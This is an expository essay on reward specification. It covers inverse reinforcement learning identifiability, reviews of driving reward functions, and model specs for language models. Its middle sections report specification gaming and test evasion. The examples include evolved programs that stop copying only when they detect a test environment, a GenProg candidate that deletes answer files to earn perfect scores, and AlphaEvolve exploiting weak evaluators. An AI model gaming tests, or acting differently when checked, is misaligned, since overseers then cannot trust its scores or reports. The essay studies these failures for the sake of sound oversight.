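For both noisy models, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and a change called S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. As long as the environment stays the same, reward functions that differ only in these ways rank every possible policy in the same order, so an overseer could use any of them to predict or judge the agent.

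Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. Suppose the robot gets −6 for an uneventful trip on the short route and −306 for a trip on which it hits someone. With a 1% risk of hitting someone, the average is −9. A second reward function gives the robot +300 for hitting someone and about −12.12 for every other trip, which also averages −9. On this street, the robot behaves identically under both functions, although the first penalises hitting people and the second rewards it. On a street where the risk is 10%, the short route averages −36 under the first function, so the robot switches to the safe route. Under the second, the short route averages about +19, so the robot keeps using it.

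Skalse and Abate prove that no observer can rule this out. If the new environment differs from the old one at all, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new one as two reward functions can be. For very small differences, the proof depends on strange rewards. For example, if hitting someone earned a million points more than an uneventful trip, raising the risk of doing so from 1% to 1.1% would add 1,000 points to the average reward. Few people would attribute such a reward to anyone. Skalse and Abate also consider adding assumptions about which rewards are plausible, and they report that most of their analysis still applies.

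A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose an overseer infers the shaped reward in the chain example and uses it to train a new agent with a discount factor of 0.87 instead of 0.9. Waiting at s1 forever now gives a return of about −3.85, while moving on to the goal still gives −4, so the new agent walks to s1 and stays there. Under the original reward, it would go to the goal. If the potential at s1 is 100 instead of 5, the new agent stays at s1 for any discount factor below about 0.899.

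### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An overseer may want to know how close an inferred reward is to the one in the specification. Subtracting one set of reward values from the other is misleading, because doubling every reward changes the values without changing the behaviour. Also, when all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs changes the values very little but favours the opposite behaviour.

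Skalse and Abate use a family of measures called STARC metrics, for "standardised reward comparison". The calculation first removes any difference due to potential shaping or redistribution, then divides each reward function by its overall size, and finally measures the distance between the results. One way to do the first step is to take some fixed policy and compute

E[R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]

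where V is the return the policy earns from each state. In the chain, take the policy of always moving on. The original reward gives V(s0) = 0.9 and V(s1) = 1, and the shaped reward gives 0.9 and −4. Both reduce to the same standard form: 0 for moving on, −0.09 for waiting at s0 and −0.1 for waiting at s1. In this form, a reader can see at once what neither the 4.5 nor the −4 made clear, which is that both rewards simply penalise waiting.

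The version of the STARC distance that Skalse and Abate use runs from 0, for reward functions that rank all policies identically, to 1, for those that rank them in opposite order. If the distance between the inferred and true rewards is small, switching to a policy that the inferred reward favours can lose only a little under the true reward, relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. If the distance is large, at least one such switch causes a large loss. Any other measure with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

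However, every STARC distance is defined for a particular environment and discount factor. On the street with a 1% risk, the distance between the reward function that penalises hitting people and the one that rewards it is zero.

### Mistakes about how the agent chooses

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its values into actions. Nobody knows this about people, and a wrong assumption can distort the inference. Skalse and Abate find that the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β, which only rescales the inferred reward. If the observer only wants to identify the best policy, the Boltzmann model also tolerates any agent that takes every action some of the time but the best ones most often. The maximum-entropy model tolerates a wrong weight on randomness. None of the three tolerates even a slight error about the discount factor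 or about how the environment works. Either error can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one on the STARC scale, a distance they consider very large.

Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. An agent with β = 1 that values one option 0.001 points above another chooses it 50.025% of the time. If the observer records 49.975%, they infer the opposite preference. The result matters less in practice because, as Skalse and Abate point out, their proof concerns agents that are nearly indifferent between their options, and few real agents are likely to be like that.

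These results concern the worst case. Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan (2021), which found that a wrong model of human behaviour could cause large errors but that a better model reduced them. Improving the model therefore seems worthwhile in practice, although no imperfect model gives a guarantee.

Human attitudes to delay are one likely source of error. Most inference algorithms assume a constant discount factor, but many psychological experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits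 that follow have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before the purchase, so it looks worthwhile. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises, a naïve one buys the membership but doesn't exercise, and a sophisticated one foresees this and never buys it. All three have the same reward function. An observer who watched the naïve person and assumed ordinary discounting would have to conclude, wrongly, that the person values owning a gym membership for its own sake.

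For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate show that behaviour determines the reward up to a generalised form of potential shaping. In almost any environment that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, this is not enough to work out what the agent ought to do if it discounted in the ordinary way. Their proof allows an exception only when both kinds of discounting reduce a reward's value equally over the first step of delay. Anyone who trains an AI system on human behaviour also has to decide whether to count the preference of the person who bought the membership or of the person who went home, which is a value commitment that more data will not settle.

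Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer cannot learn a person's values and irrationality together just by choosing the simplest combination that explains what they do. Suppose somebody keeps buying gym memberships but goes home instead of exercising. Four different explanations predict this same behaviour. She may value her health and have a weak will. She may be perfectly rational and value doing exactly what she does at each moment. She may value nothing and act from habit. Or she may hate doing exactly those things and always choose the option that is worst by her own standards.

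We can measure the simplicity of each explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. If the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour has K bits, the habit explanation needs K bits plus a short instruction to ignore all values. The perfectly rational explanation needs K bits plus a short instruction to reward whatever that program does, and the self-defeating one is the perfectly rational one with two minus signs added. The weak-willed explanation also has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than K bits. The absurd explanations are therefore always within a small, fixed number of bits of the simplest possible explanation.

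The theorem still allows an observer to infer her values, but the observer has to use something besides behaviour and simplicity, such as the assumption that she reasons in roughly the same way when she pursues different goals, or that she usually tells the truth about what she wants. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases and rewards in separate steps, and Skalse and Abate report that this approach met significant practical difficulties.

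### Beliefs and values

Until now, the observer has also known what the agent believes about its environment. Suppose one delivery robot believes the short route has a 1% risk of collision and assigns a collision −300 points, while another believes the risk is 10% and assigns a collision −30 points. Both expect to lose 3 points per trip to collisions, so both value the short route at −9 and take it.

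This is not a quirk of the numbers. Let P(s) be the probability that an agent gives to each state of the world, and let U(s, a) be the value of action a in that state. The agent ranks its actions by the sum of P(s)U(s, a) over all states. Now choose any other probabilities Q(s) that are above zero wherever P(s) is, and define

U′(s, a) = U(s, a) × P(s)/Q(s)

If Q(s)U′(s, a) equals P(s)U(s, a) for every state and action, an agent with beliefs Q and values U′ makes the same choices as an agent with beliefs P and values U. If both are noisy, they also make the same mistakes. Behaviour reveals only the product of belief and value, which an observer can divide between the two in any way.

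A side bet would reveal how likely each robot thinks it is that someone will step into the road only if a point is worth as much to the robot when someone does as when nobody does. Suppose the bet returns 100 points if someone steps into the road. If the condition holds, the robot that believes in a 1% risk should stake up to 1 point, and the one that believes in a 10% risk should stake up to 10. But if the second robot cares a tenth as much about everything that happens when someone steps into the road, including its winnings, it will also stake only 1 point.

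Economists call this state-dependent utility, and it is common among people. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, and money may be worth less to someone who is too ill to spend it. Leonard Savage's theorem derives a unique set of beliefs and a utility function, unique up to scale, from an agent's choices, but his axioms require that the value of an outcome not depend on the state in which it occurs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that most current AI systems violate axioms of this kind. It also argues that beliefs an observer fits to behaviour need not reflect anything the agent has learned, since the observer may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random.

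The complete class theorems, which Abraham Wald began to prove in the 1940s, have the same limit. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. With finitely many states, and some technical conditions, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. The proof takes the loss function as given and finds only a weight for each state, though people sometimes cite the result as a reason to think that any sensible agent acts as if it had beliefs. If the losses in one state were ten times as large, the same rule would be optimal with a tenth of the relative weight on that state. So a heavy weight on accidents could mean that the agent thinks them likely or that it minds them very much.

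### From known goals to a world model

An overseer who knows an agent's goals can infer more from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues relate three problems, each of which uses two of the agent's policy, goal and world model to work out the third. In planning, an agent works out a policy from a goal and a world model. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer partly works out the goal from a policy and a world model. They prove that an observer can also work out the world model from a policy and a set of goals.

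The agent in their theorem takes instructions. A goal might be to reach some state eventually, or on the next step, and the overseer can combine goals into sequences of up to n stages or offer a choice between sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see all of it, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Under these conditions, the policy determines the probability P of each possible transition to within

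√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues, without looking inside it or asking it anything. Suppose the delivery robot can aim either for at most k collisions in 100 trips on the short route or for more than k, and its first move shows which it has chosen. If a perfectly competent robot chooses "more than 0" when k is 0 and "at most 1" when k is 1, the risk of a collision on each trip must be between about 0.7% and 1.7%.

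Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

For safety, the bound's weak point is rare events. If an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of 101 stages, and the true risk of a collision is 1%, the bound allows an error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the risk itself. Reducing that error to 0.1 points would require the agent to do equally well on goals of about 22,000 stages. Richens and colleagues accept that a less than perfect agent need not have learned about improbable transitions. They also prove that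 an agent that is only good at achieving immediate results need not have a world model, so no procedure could extract one from its policy.

As stated, the theorem recovers how the environment actually works, because it assumes that the agent succeeds. Richens and colleagues also give a version for an agent that acts consistently with its own model, whether or not that model is right, and the same procedure then recovers what the agent believes. An overseer could in principle use this to get round the trade-off between beliefs and values, by setting the agent known goals to discover its beliefs and then watching what it does when left to itself to infer its values. This would work only if the agent pursued the assigned goals as well as it could and acted on the same beliefs both times, and an agent with something to hide might do neither.

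### What narrows the answer down

Watching an agent in several environments helps a good deal in inferring its objective. If the delivery robot is optimal, it takes the short route whenever 6 minutes plus 300 times the risk is less than 10 minutes. An overseer who moves it from street to street will see it switch to the safe route when the risk passes 1.33%, and can divide the 4-minute difference by 1.33% to recover the weight of 300. Work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016), which Richens and colleagues cite, and by Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2021), which Skalse and Abate cite, supports this approach in more general settings.

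But this inference works only if the robot knows the risks. If it believed every street was ten times as dangerous as it is, it would switch at an actual risk of 0.133%, and the overseer would infer a penalty of 3,000. The overseer therefore has to control the robot's beliefs about the risks as well as the risks themselves, perhaps by giving it long experience on each street. The inference also assumes that the robot's penalty for a collision is the same on every street.

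Changing an agent's environment can also reveal knowledge that giving it new goals does not. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent that is merely good at many goals in an unchanging environment may not know which of two simultaneous events causes the other.

Access to the agent's internals could directly remove the trade-off between beliefs and values, as a labelled world model does. Richens and colleagues note that interpreting an ordinary neural network's activations may uncover knowledge that doesn't show in its behaviour, for instance because the agent plans badly. They also warn that when researchers train a second model to read the activations, it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the network or in the second model. A later section describes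 experiments of this kind.

Overseers can also combine demonstrations with other evidence, such as people's comparisons of two trips, although raters who see only part of what happened introduce further ambiguity. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of evidence as a constraint that rules out some reward functions, and calls those that remain the feasible set. Most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the answer whose largest possible error across the set is smallest. If the task is to name a reward function, this answer may be one that the evidence has ruled out, because it lies between the remaining candidates.

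They choose this cautious rule because they have no basis for calling one surviving reward more probable than another. An overseer who had such a basis could reasonably prefer the answer that is best on average. Their rule has the advantage of showing how much the evidence leaves undecided.

In the paper's one small experiment, a simulated person called Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three objects on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how strongly she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left, and the correct answer is 0.39. Using six pieces of feedback, all consistent with her true values and free of sampling error, the method could only narrow the answer to between −0.62 and 1.02. Its estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary value from that range could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because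 the range includes zero, the feedback didn't settle which policy Alice preferred.

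## Reviews of published reward and fitness functions

An overseer who has the written objective doesn't have to infer it from behaviour. Knox and colleagues took reward functions from published research on autonomous driving and calculated which outcomes each would score higher in situations its designers may never have considered. They reviewed 19 papers, including all they could find on the subject at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in detail.

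The review proposes eight checks for reward functions used in autonomous driving. A reward function is flawed if it fails any of the first four: it rewards behaviour that should help rather than results, it ranks two drives in the opposite order from the one people agree on, it favours riskier driving than people would accept, or it has a loophole that a trained car has learned to use. The other four checks cover warning signs: an outcome may be missing from the formula, two terms may count the same outcome twice, the designers may have tuned the formula until the car drove well, or they may have published only part of the specification.

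Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly rewarded or penalised behaviour rather than results, for example by penalising every lane change, even one that would take the car further from an unpredictable pedestrian. One highway reward gives 0.5 points for overtaking a vehicle and subtracts 10 for a collision, so on those two terms alone, 20 overtakes cancel out a crash. Potential-based shaping would subtract the 0.5 points if the other vehicle got ahead again, but this reward doesn't. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used bonuses or penalties of this sort, and none of the eight showed that these left the best policy unchanged.

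### Crashing halfway or staying parked

To test the order of preference, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return. (In the tenth paper, the car apparently couldn't collide with anything.)

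The reward published with the CARLA simulator, one of the seven, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and subtracts 2 if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane. As Knox and colleagues read the formula, a collision that does the maximum possible damage loses 0.00002 points, which the car earns back by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a 1 km route, staying parked earns 0 points, crashing halfway earns 501 and completing the trip earns 1,003. Because a crash ends the drive, the car misses the 500 or so points it would have earned on the second half, so the reward favours driving safely if the car can. But it also favours setting off over staying parked, even for a car that can't drive safely.

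Another of the seven, from CIRL, subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. It also adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so a car travelling at 60 km/h offsets that penalty in a sixth of a second. The CIRL paper was the only one of the ten that described its specification thoroughly, so publishing the whole formula evidently isn't enough to prevent this kind of mistake.

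These results concern the reward formulas and do not show how the trained cars drove. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-road safety standards.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward function can give a higher expected return for staying parked than for a drive that is sure to crash, and still give a higher one for driving when a crash is very likely. To find where this ranking changes, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point, the chance of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

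Suppose a reward gives 0 for staying parked, 100 for a successful trip and −400 for a crash. If the chance of success is p, driving has an expected return of 100p − 400(1 − p), which is 0 when p = 0.8. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked if the car completes more than four trips per crash. Since the crash happens halfway through a trip, the break-even point is 4.5 trip lengths per collision, or 45 km if each trip is 10 km. A car that crashes every 50 km would thus score better by driving than by staying parked, even though the crash penalty is four times the reward for a successful trip.

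More generally, with G for the return, the number of successful trips per crash at the indifference point is

(G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

One of the two rewards that ranked parking above a guaranteed crash was for crossing a junction. It gives 1 point for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until the 20-second limit. A car can therefore crash on about one crossing in six, or once every 110 metres, and score as well as a car that waits. Their calculations leave out discounting, but applying the system's discount factor of 0.99 at every step raises the distance between crashes only to about 145 metres.

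The strictest of the nine rewards, from a system called LeTS-Drive, breaks even at one collision every 1.02 km. That is about 2,000 times the collision rate Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, which they calculated by multiplying the age group's collision rate by 37 to account for alcohol.

The comparison is rough. The human figures cover only collisions reported to the police, which excludes many minor bumps. The LeTS-Drive penalty also rises with the square of the car's speed, and the calculation assumes a crash at about 1.35 metres per second, which is walking pace. (The paper's appendix prints a return of −515.71 for this crash, but the reward function defined there gives about −2,342, which I used to calculate the 1.02 km figure.) If the crash happened at 54 km/h and nothing else changed, the reward would break even at roughly 100 km per collision,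 still far below the teenager's roughly 2,000.

Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths where the papers didn't give them, but they expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same qualitative results. They also say they don't mean to condemn the research, much of which they consider excellent.

Probably nobody on these teams decided that a crash every kilometre was acceptable. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. The resulting weights reflect what helped one learning algorithm in one simulator, and nobody had to consider how bad a collision is. A fully written formula can therefore contain a value commitment that its designers never noticed, although anyone who has the formula can find it with a few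 lines of arithmetic.

One defence of light collision penalties is that heavy ones stop the car from learning to drive. To match the drunk teenager on 10 km trips, the reward in the example above would need a crash return of about −20,000 instead of −400. Driving would then beat parking only once the car completed more than 99.5% of its trips. A beginner that crashes constantly would correctly learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs to improve.

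Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that designers should solve it by changing the training method rather than the objective. Designers could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The specification would state the true value throughout, so outsiders would know what the designers were aiming for. This seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues leave it to later work to show that cars can learn this way.

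They also suggest expressing every term in money, so that designers don't have to invent exchange rates between minutes, fuel and injuries. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. People can reasonably dispute that figure, but its meaning is clear, unlike that of a collision weight of 0.00002.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a more general version of the preference check. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between examples of behaviour. Unlike earlier measures of the distance between reward functions, it doesn't need a correct reward function to compare with, which designers usually don't have. The result still depends on whose preferences the designers collect and which examples they show. If none of the examples shows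 a parked car, for instance, the coefficient can't reveal that the reward function scores a crash above staying parked.

### What evolution finds in a fitness function

Evolutionary methods often find cases that no designer thought to test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose experiments surprised them. In many of these accounts, the winning candidate scored highly but was useless.

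Peter Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures, built from blocks, that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced some creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also some tall towers that didn't move. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would get nothing. Some scores rose almost tenfold. When Krcah watched the creatures, he saw that the highest-scoring ones were long thin poles with a few large blocks on top. They kicked off from the ground and toppled over head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

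Both formulas rewarded height however a creature achieved it. Anyone who had thought of a tower could have calculated its score before the first experiment, as Knox and colleagues calculated the return for a parked car. It would have been much harder to think of a top-heavy pole doing a somersault. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the second experiment was a great success.

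Charles Ofria had a similar problem with a rule for removing candidates. He was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates and didn't want them to evolve faster copying at the same time. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment.

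Ofria next made the test inputs vary in the same way as the normal ones. The programs then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its surviving descendants could still copy faster. Ofria had written a rule against fast copying, but it selected for slow copying only during the test. He finally fixed the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

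Researchers could usually repair the score once they saw the problem, and in a simulation, finding it afterwards does little harm. But one repair was not always enough. In another case, physicists supplied an energy model for an evolutionary algorithm to use in searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

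Lehman and colleagues think digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often when they select for something other than what they meant to. Their collection can't show how often this happens, though, because they asked for surprising stories and chose 32 of the 90 submitted.

### Tests as scoring functions

When the candidates are computer programs, the fitness function is often a set of tests. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, makes random changes to a program and favours the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate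 deleted the files, after which it and other equally broken candidates received perfect scores.

A programmer who wrote these tests would assume that anyone writing code to pass them was trying to sort numbers. The tests didn't include that assumption, so it didn't constrain GenProg.

Newer systems use language models to propose the changes, which makes the search far more capable but just as dependent on the score. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models edit a program and a fixed evaluation procedure scores the result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its use on a wide range of mathematical problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited weaknesses in the evaluation instead of solving the problem. Some weaknesses arose because the evaluation checked a condition at a finite number of points when it had to hold everywhere.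 For example, if a function must be positive everywhere and the evaluation checks it at a thousand points, a function that dips below zero between those points still gets a full score. Other weaknesses came from relying on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers.

The same work shows why designers may deliberately score something other than their goal. One problem involved arranging cylinders so that they touch. The obvious score, the number that touch, gives no credit for a near miss. A score based on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful. Mathematicians can use this substitute because they can check the final arrangement against the original problem. A designer who rewards a car for staying near the middle of its lane has no equally clear test of whether the car drives well.

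*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in geometry, states that nobody can interpret a result without considering the test cases, the features the program can use, the penalties and tie-breakers, and the stopping criteria. Although this problem is pure mathematics, the designers of a driving reward make their value commitments in largely the same places.

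*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit code. The system starts with one agent, which modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The researchers' software scores the new agent on programming tasks, and agents with higher scores are more likely to produce further agents. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks taken from real software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%.

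Zhang and colleagues state their assumption that an agent with a higher score is a better programmer and better at improving itself. They warn that if the tests don't measure something important, such as safety, the process could make the omission worse with each generation. They ran the agents in isolated environments, monitored the changes and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

They chose SWE-bench Verified because people had already screened it, and they assumed every task in it was solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that AI models had often failed. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. If a test rejects correct solutions, an agent that remembers the accepted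 answer can pass while one that works out a different correct answer fails, so the score partly rewards knowing the benchmark.

The percentage applies only to problems that models kept failing, so it does not mean that most of the benchmark is faulty. The audit also does not show that the evolved agent's progress was illusory. Zhang and colleagues tested their best SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection, and it solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. But human screening had missed at least 82 flawed problems in a benchmark that researchers were using both to compare systems and to evolve them.

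### Rewards written by language models

Language models now also do the trial and error that Knox and colleagues found in driving research. A model writes several reward functions as computer code, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best one in light of the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) writes the underlying problem as

R* ∈ arg max E[F(A(R))]

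where R is a candidate reward, A(R) is the policy that training produces from it, and F is a score for that policy. The best reward R* is whichever one leads to the highest average score. In one run, a model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never did.

This moves the main value commitment from the reward function R to the fitness function F. Anyone can read the winning reward's code, but its weights were selected because they led to a high F score, so an overseer also needs to know what F measures. In many of these methods, F is a benchmark score. In others, it comes from a second AI model that evaluates images of the robot.

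*A Bird's-Eye View* compared six published methods, and two of its authors then watched recordings of the trained robots. Nine of the 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training was the cause, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one to make the humanoid hop backwards and the other to make it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, which showed that the fault was in the benchmark's formula. Like the calculations by Knox and colleagues, the hand-written programs test the specification without training anything.

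The same work includes a simulated care robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg. A person watching a recording can't easily see force, and raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task matched the benchmark score much less closely for care robots (a correlation of 0.36) than for robot arms doing simple jobs (0.78). A model that judges from images probably has the same difficulty. In this study, one such model scored recordings in which the camera angle hid the relevant outcome, until people viewed the recordings and noticed the problem.

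There were only two raters, both of them authors, and they agreed less about what looks natural than about whether the robot had completed its task. However, the backwards hop and the force on the arm don't depend on their opinions.

### Reward Reports

Better documentation could make some of these problems easier to find. The Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022 have six sections, covering the system's basic details, what it is meant to optimise, its effects on institutions and stakeholders, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. Designers have to say which measures they left out of the reward but still monitor, how they set the scale of each term, and any known reward hacking in the field. They also name events that would trigger a review, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold. A log records each change and the reason for it, so readers can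 compare what the designers expected with what happened.

Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, to prepare a report on it. Meta had already published documentation for the underlying language model. In the report, they raised further questions, including how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation. They also wrote reports on a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, and invited others to contribute more. Because Gilbert and colleagues wrote these examples themselves, the examples show what a report can contain but not whether developers would keep one up to date for years.

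A Reward Report would have shown readers that the driving teams chose their weights by trial and error, but not necessarily what those weights imply. The template includes a question about how designers scaled the terms, but none about the indifference point. A single line would be enough to state that, under the junction reward, waiting becomes the better choice only if the car crashes more often than once every 110 metres.

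## Stress tests of written specifications for language models

The designers of a driving reward must express every priority as a number, even if they never work out what the number implies. Companies that build language models write many of their priorities in ordinary sentences, in a document called a model specification or a constitution, and train the model to follow it. Nobody can calculate from such a document how much kindness a model should give up for honesty, but researchers can look for requests where following one principle means breaking another and see how models respond.

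OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, with the announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026), the spec has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation; harm minimisation; honesty and transparency; human agency; and care.

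A "chain of command" settles many of the conflicts. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. The top level includes hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Users can override the default of truthfulness only explicitly, but the model can adjust its tone from context alone. A user who asks for a mocking "roast" should generally get one, because the request outranks the default against abuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), compared the October text with its predecessor and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

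The hierarchy ranks OpenAI above developers and developers above users, in addition to ranking principles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. This is a stated commitment about whose interests count, and not every user would share it. Moving a rule up or down the hierarchy can also change a commitment without changing its wording. In October 2026, OpenAI moved the control of side effects from the top level to one that users can override.

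Some passages state a trade-off outright. Suppose a user tells GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, GPT should hold off until the user explicitly overrides the earlier instruction, and then order the cake. The gym membership example in the section on inference raised the same conflict between a person's earlier and later selves, and more data about behaviour could not settle it. OpenAI has decided in favour of the later self, and people can object because the decision is in writing. Mowshowitz, for example, thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly.

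Other passages leave the trade-off to GPT's judgement. If a user wants to send an angry email, GPT can, "when appropriate", raise the possibility that they will regret it, but it must not treat its prediction as the user's decision. GPT has to judge how likely or serious the regret must be before mentioning it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its specification for them a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. To predict what Claude will do about the cake, a reader would presumably have to predict how a person of good character would handle it, and people of good character differ in how they would handle it.

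### From sentences to training signals

Suppose a user has to address the company's board in half an hour and wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft in light of the written principles and revises it. The developers train the model on the revisions. The model then compares answers against the principles, and its verdicts supply the reward for reinforcement learning. (The next section explains how reward models learn from comparisons of this kind.)

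A critic will add the caveats if it applies a principle about honesty and leave them out if it applies one about following instructions. If the document contains both principles but doesn't rank them, the critic chooses between them, and training extends that choice to thousands of other requests.

Rule-based rewards, a 2024 method, divide a specification into small yes-or-no statements, such as "contains profanity", and combine them with explicit ranking rules to produce a score. This leaves the critic less discretion, but someone still has to choose the statements and rank them. Deliberative alignment, described by OpenAI researchers the same year, trains a model to reason through the safety rules before it answers. The model then exercises more of the discretion during the conversation, when it has to decide which rule applies. OpenAI says the method helps but isn't a complete solution,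 partly because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Maarten Buyl and colleagues, 2025) found a significant amount of this discretion in the judgements of both human annotators and AI models, even when both had a detailed specification. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that annotators and training algorithms have to arbitrate wherever the principles conflict or give too little guidance. A value commitment can therefore come from people who wrote none of the document, and an outsider would need their annotations to find it. Arduin Findeis and colleagues showed in 2024 that researchers can infer a set of principles from preference data, which exposes assumptions that nobody had written down.

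### Forcing a choice between two values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far of a published specification, reported in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. Most of them work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They tested OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025 because it was the only detailed specification any developer had published.

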